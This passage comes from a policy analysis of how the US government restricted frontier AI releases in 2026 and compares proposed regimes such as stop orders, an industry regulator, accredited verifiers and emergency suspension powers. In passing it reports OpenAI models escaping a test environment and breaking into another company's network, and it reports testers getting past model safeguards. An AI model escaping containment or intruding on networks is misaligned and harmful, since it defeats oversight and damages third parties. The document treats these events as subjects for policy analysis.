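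It is less clear whether officials chose the customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear the partners first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

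After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

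### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the June order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. On 9 September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) complained that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

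In late September Trump said that AI executives had signed a separate voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members, who include the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. The FTC already had its own powers, including the power to subpoena developers.

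### Was this licensing?

Critics call the result de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did, because a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product will not feel free to refuse a request.

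| Date in 2026 | Government action | Could the developer refuse? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Yes | The full text |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Press accounts of the letter, and Anthropic's statements |
| 25–26 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | In law, apparently yes | OpenAI's statement and press reports |
| 1 August | Framework for reviewing models | In law, yes | Nothing official about its contents |

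The label is literally correct for Anthropic, which needed a licence to give foreigners access, though not for the release itself. For OpenAI it is an inference about motive, but one that officials' statements support. Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Requests from the Commerce Department are also not quite voluntary, because in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls there, told a House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026).

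The think tank is less convincing when it calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The order's denial of licensing applies only to powers that might be read into one section. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and Lutnick relied on export-control law. Axios reported that the White House official cited the order as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing, which was wrong for the same reason. The order created no licensing system, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from demanding a licence ten days later.

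The department does not appear to have used the power against another developer's model since. If it never does, its action in June 2026 may come to look like an improvised response to one model, but developers will still have to plan for the possibility that the department uses the power again.

### The officials' reasons

The government's main reason was that these models could help foreign spies and criminals break into computers. According to TechSpot's account of the GPT-5.6 delay, the administration also wanted American intelligence agencies to find the threats first. This aim is reasonable because a head start helps defenders.

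Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving any details, and that it never refused to fix anything. Both sources were anonymous, and no public document settles the matter.

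The technical dispute is easier to assess. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon had found with Fable. If so, this evidence suggests that withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could test the claim. Officials might answer that they worried less about those flaws than about a better way around the safeguards, which would give attackers access to the capabilities of Mythos, the underlying model. That is a fair worry, but Kessler gave the committee no detail, saying only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks".

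Five Democratic U.S. senators who criticised the process still agreed that some control was needed. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network, and wrote that the government "cannot be passive". On the day it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

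### Objections to how they did it

Much of the criticism is about secrecy. The senators asked what the standards were, which officials were responsible and how to appeal. De Mooy adds that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models under unpublished criteria. She also says the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. She accepts that some test details must stay secret but sees no reason to hide how many models the government has reviewed or how long the reviews took.

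The Commerce Department's legal authority for the directive is also uncertain. The department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, usually of chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere. Kessler told the committee that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on whether the department had exceeded its authority. A company that is losing sales every day has little reason to spend months in court if it can settle in three weeks.

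Favouritism is another concern. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk, and some observers wondered whether the June letter was part of the same dispute. That seems less likely because the department lifted the controls quickly and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to limit a release. The Center for American Progress worries more about what a president could do with the same discretion, such as giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did, because the framework is unpublished.

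The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June letter, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. A better example is the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, which had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help.

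### China's filing system

China has required something close to approval since August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the internet regulator. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice the company waits for officials to accept it before launching. By the end of March 2025 they had accepted 346 services.

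The system has written pass marks, which the American one lacks. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The hospital-hacking model refuses 98 percent of attempts at misuse, so it could pass that kind of test. The rules also exempt any model that a company uses only internally, no matter how dangerous it is.

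Chinese officials have processed hundreds of AI products without halting the industry. But a model's refusals are among the easiest things to test, and an agency that had to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe would need much harder tests and more time for each one.

### Old faults and new ones

State securities officials applied tests such as "fair, just and equitable", which gave a company little idea whether it would pass. Developers in 2026 have had even less guidance, at least those that did not see the framework. As in the states, companies and officials have mostly settled what must change through negotiation. Anthropic retrained its filter so that it could offer Fable again, and Altman said OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials.

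A single government has also treated similar AI models inconsistently, much as different states used to reach different verdicts on the same stock. It ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale but left alone weaker ones that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws. OpenAI, by contrast, received a request before its launch and kept some customers throughout.

The effect on competition is harder to judge. Blue sky laws seem to have helped small banks by keeping rival investments away from their depositors. The June 2026 restrictions hurt two of the leading AI developers rather than protecting them. The August framework looks more favourable to them, since large companies saw it first and can afford to keep engineers in Washington, as OpenAI did during its review. Open-source developers would also find it hard to stage a release, because anyone who receives the weights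 can pass them on. Nobody has yet measured whether the restrictions or the framework have kept a competitor out.

Government control of AI releases may be less biased toward refusal than state control of securities was. A Kansas commissioner had more to lose by approving a security than by refusing it. Trump's officials faced pressure to restrict releases from people afraid of cyberattacks, but also pressure to allow them from a president afraid of falling behind China. Both restrictions ended within three weeks.

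The main objection of principle to merit review, that it overrules adults who want to gamble with their own money, does not carry over to AI. It applied when a state official refused Dry Creek's shares, but an official who holds back the hospital-hacking model is protecting patients who never agreed to the risk. The patients' interest also makes secrecy harder to defend. An investor in Kansas at least knew that the commissioner had refused the shares, but under the present arrangement a hospital might never learn that officials had found a model dangerous and let the developer release it anyway.

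## Can disclosure be combined with a power to stop a release?

Yes, and several American proposals from the summer of 2026 would combine the two. They differ most in the grounds for stopping a release. A power to act against false reports would cover a developer that hides a danger, but stopping a developer that openly discloses one requires a power to judge whether the model is safe.

### An honest report on a dangerous model

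Suppose the developer of the hospital-hacking model publishes a complete and truthful safety case. The developer describes the model's hacking ability, reports how often users get past its refusals, and discloses that it looked for a fix and found none. It estimates a 3 percent chance that a criminal will use the model to kill more than 50 patients in the coming year, and argues that the benefits to security firms outweigh this risk. Outside experts check the figures and agree with them.

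### A copy of the 1933 Act

Under a law that closely copied the Securities Act, the developer would file this safety case with an agency and wait twenty days. Staff would check it against a list of required tests and the developer's own records. If they found a material falsehood or a missing result, the agency could issue a stop order. The order would keep the model off the market until the developer corrected the document. The developer could contest the order at a hearing and then in court. If the agency did nothing, the developer could release the model on the twentieth day.

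This would be a much stronger law than California's SB 53. A developer that earns $10 million a day from a model would lose $300 million during a 30-day stop order, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. The waiting period would matter most when a developer plans to post a model's weights, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with bipartisan support in July, would partly combine disclosure with a power to stop a release. A developer that blacked out passages in its transparency report would have to send the Commerce Department the full text. A knowing falsehood could cost the developer up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. A judge might use an injunction to halt sales until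 the developer corrected the report, much like a stop order, but the bill does not specify this use and sets no waiting period.

Neither the bill's reporting rules nor a faithful copy of the 1933 Act would stop the honest developer, because its report contains nothing to correct. The developer's claim that the benefits justify the risk is an opinion, and it has disclosed all the facts behind that opinion. Agency staff could send letters and hope the developer gives in, but the developer could insist on releasing the model on the twentieth day after filing.

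The securities model works only when the people who bear a risk can refuse it. Officials could let Dry Creek sell its shares once it had told the truth, because investors could still decline to buy them. If officials let an AI release go ahead on the same terms, the developer decides for the hospital's patients that a 3 percent risk is acceptable.

The example is extreme, since few developers would describe a danger so frankly and then release the model anyway. A developer is more likely to skip an awkward test or describe a bad result vaguely, and a stop order could deal with both.

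### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers. The SEC can approve, edit or veto its rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The new body would regulate Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs.

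Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The plan would therefore move from confidential disclosure to merit review. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the outset, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

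Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, which Claims Journal (2026) reprinted, said it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, which officials had circulated internally.

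Mark Thomas had made the case for such a body in April, in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*. He argued that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers, so the rules have to bind every developer at once. In July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) supplied many of the details that Hassabis and Bessent had left open. The body's staff would test models before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to a supervising government agency, and then to a federal court. The agency would have to approve every rule, and could write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

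Thomas doubts that the SEC should be that agency. It has the most experience supervising self-regulators, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. The comparison with FINRA is also looser than its supporters suggest, because FINRA polices brokers' conduct and does not decide whether a stock is too risky to sell.

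The obvious danger is that the regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, which is known as capture. Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three on the board. But each new independent member would need the support of most industry members, so developers could reject anyone they expected to be tough. Thomas also expects rivals to demand scrutiny of one another. They might, but a handful of companies facing the same examiners could equally agree to gentle treatment for all. They would also all benefit from rules that newcomers could not afford, much as small banks in Kansas gained from strict rules on securities.

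The best argument for an industry body is that it could hire people who understand the models. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, and says Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Three hundred such engineers would cost $300 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top category covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Five such developers would together spend at least $16.7 billion a year, and the engineers would cost less than 2 percent of that. But government pay may be less of an obstacle than Thomas thinks, since British and American government testers have already found ways past the safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

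If an industry body's tests were compulsory, the body could stop the honest developer's release, but whether it did would depend on what a model had to do to pass. A test like China's, which only counts refusals, could let the hospital-hacking model through.

### Accredited verifiers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that only the government decide whether a developer's safety framework is good enough. Private verifiers could eventually check whether the developer follows its framework.

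Government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI sees no healthy market for private verifiers yet. Later, each developer would also hire an accredited verifier for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If enough good verifiers emerged, the developer and the government would each choose one, and those two would do most of the examining. The developer would pay its verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports much of this, since auditors reported more honestly when someone other than the company they audited assigned and paid them.

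ARI's plan would probably stop the honest developer's release. Government examiners could find the safeguards inadequate, and if the developer disagreed, deployment would halt until the two sides settled the dispute. The plan sets no fixed waiting period, so a developer that could not correct the safeguards might wait indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers a harder job and less power. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model with fifty million subscribers would pass if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 percent and fail if it were 2 percent. Two careful verifiers' estimates could easily differ by that much, and the developer would choose which verifier to hire.

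A verifier who judged the hospital-hacking model too dangerous could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to say how it planned to respond and publish a redacted version of the verifier's report. The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the changes, though Commerce's rules might.

The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Unlike an underwriter, a verifier would have little money at stake and would mainly fear losing its licence. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners work alongside the verifiers, then reduce it once the public depends on the verifiers.

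### An emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use upon finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definitions make this power broader than it sounds. Its definition of catastrophic risk largely follows SB 53 but adds help with cyber weapons, so the bill could cover an attack on a hospital that a criminal directs step by step. A risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending, even if the harm itself is not close. Read literally, the bill would let the Secretary stop the honest developer and cite the developer's own 3 percent estimate as evidence, though a court might read "imminent" more strictly.

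The Secretary could start with a provisional order of up to 45 days, and could issue it without warning in urgent cases. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it indefinitely but would need a new finding each time. For a developer that can't fix the problem, this could amount to a ban that the government has to justify again about four times a year.

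Courts could review a final order. Until one was issued, they could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days. A provisional order of the same length could begin and end without a judge considering whether the model was dangerous.

ARI's version would involve courts much sooner. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the order would stay in force while the court considered the request. This seems better, because the public would lose little protection and officials would have to defend their evidence promptly. The Center for American Progress also wants court review of any temporary restriction, along with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

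Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, which they could hardly do after posting the weights. Fines would run to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

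An emergency power is only useful if the official who holds it learns of the danger in time. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act requires only verifiers to alert the Secretary, and that only about five companies would be large enough to need a verifier. The bill also provides no money for the new office that would run the system, and no power to subpoena a developer after an incident. Even if warned, the Secretary could choose not to act.

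| | Copy of the 1933 Act | Thomas's industry body | ARI's examiners | Emergency power in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Agency staff | The body's staff | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard | The filing is true and complete | Rules that the body drafts and an agency approves | Federal minimum standards | No imminent catastrophic risk |
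| Wait before release | 20 days | Until the model passes | No fixed period | None |
| Who can stop a release | The agency, if the filing is false or incomplete | The body or the agency, if the model fails | The government, if safeguards are inadequate | The Secretary, if the model is too dangerous |
| Appeal | Hearing, then court | Board, agency, then court | Court, for emergency orders | Hearing, then court after a final order |
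| The honest developer | Releases the model | Depends on the pass mark | Probably has to wait | Has to stop if the Secretary acts |

### The price of honesty

If officials can stop a release because they judge the model dangerous, companies have a reason to understate the dangers in their safety cases, since a frank one could give officials grounds to stop it. The Securities Act largely avoids this problem because its stop orders target false statements, so a company can protect itself by being candid.

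Suppose the honest developer would earn $10 million a day from the hospital-hacking model. A 90-day suspension would cost it $900 million. If it hid the danger and the government took 90 days to find out, the FRONTIER Act's fine for one false statement would be at most $90 million. Lawsuits from investors and victims could add much more, but a developer that expected to escape them would make more money by lying.

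*Congress moves at tech pace* recommends learning from aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss almost always escape punishment. ARI similarly says that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. This protection helps with past mistakes, but when a disclosure could stop a release, the main harm to the developer is the suspension itself, which officials cannot waive without allowing the release of a dangerous model. A law that lets officials stop dangerous models must therefore provide for outside testers who can find the danger without the developer's help, and for fines larger than the profit from hiding it.

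### Supervising the company

Officials could also supervise the developer as a whole instead of reviewing each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025 and proposed applying rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research. ARI's plan includes a standing team of examiners at each developer, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

This approach suits AI because examiners who are always present can watch internal use and don't have to decide whether an update is large enough to count as a new model. They would also already know the company's tests when it wanted to release something, which could reduce delay.

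Deciding which companies to cover is harder. A developer counts as large under the FRONTIER Act only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would not need a safety framework or annual audit, however capable its models were. ARI's threshold has no revenue test and would cover any company that has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although dangerous models may become cheaper to build.

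Company supervision would not be enough in the case of the honest developer. Its managers may be careful and keep perfect records but still be wrong to accept a 3 percent chance of killing more than 50 patients. The examiners would need the power to overrule the decision to release that particular model.

### Replacing the state laws before the federal one works

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI safety disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. The bill sets no end date for this, whereas an earlier draft would have displaced state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

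It also sets no delay. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, California could from that day no longer make developers publish and follow safety frameworks. Commerce would have until 28 August to write minimum standards for the federal frameworks, and developers would not have to publish those frameworks until 1 March 2028. If Commerce licensed the first verifier in January 2028, no developer would have to hire one until January 2029. The Secretary's emergency power would start at once, before any verifier had a duty to warn of danger.

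Supporters of a single national law reasonably want to spare developers from differing state rules, but the three existing state laws are so similar that ending them a year early would help developers little. Congress could let each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect. ARI would go further and let states keep stricter rules. Under its plan, obeying federal law would automatically satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

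Congress still had time to change the bill in the autumn. In late August, one of its cosponsors was pressing for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.
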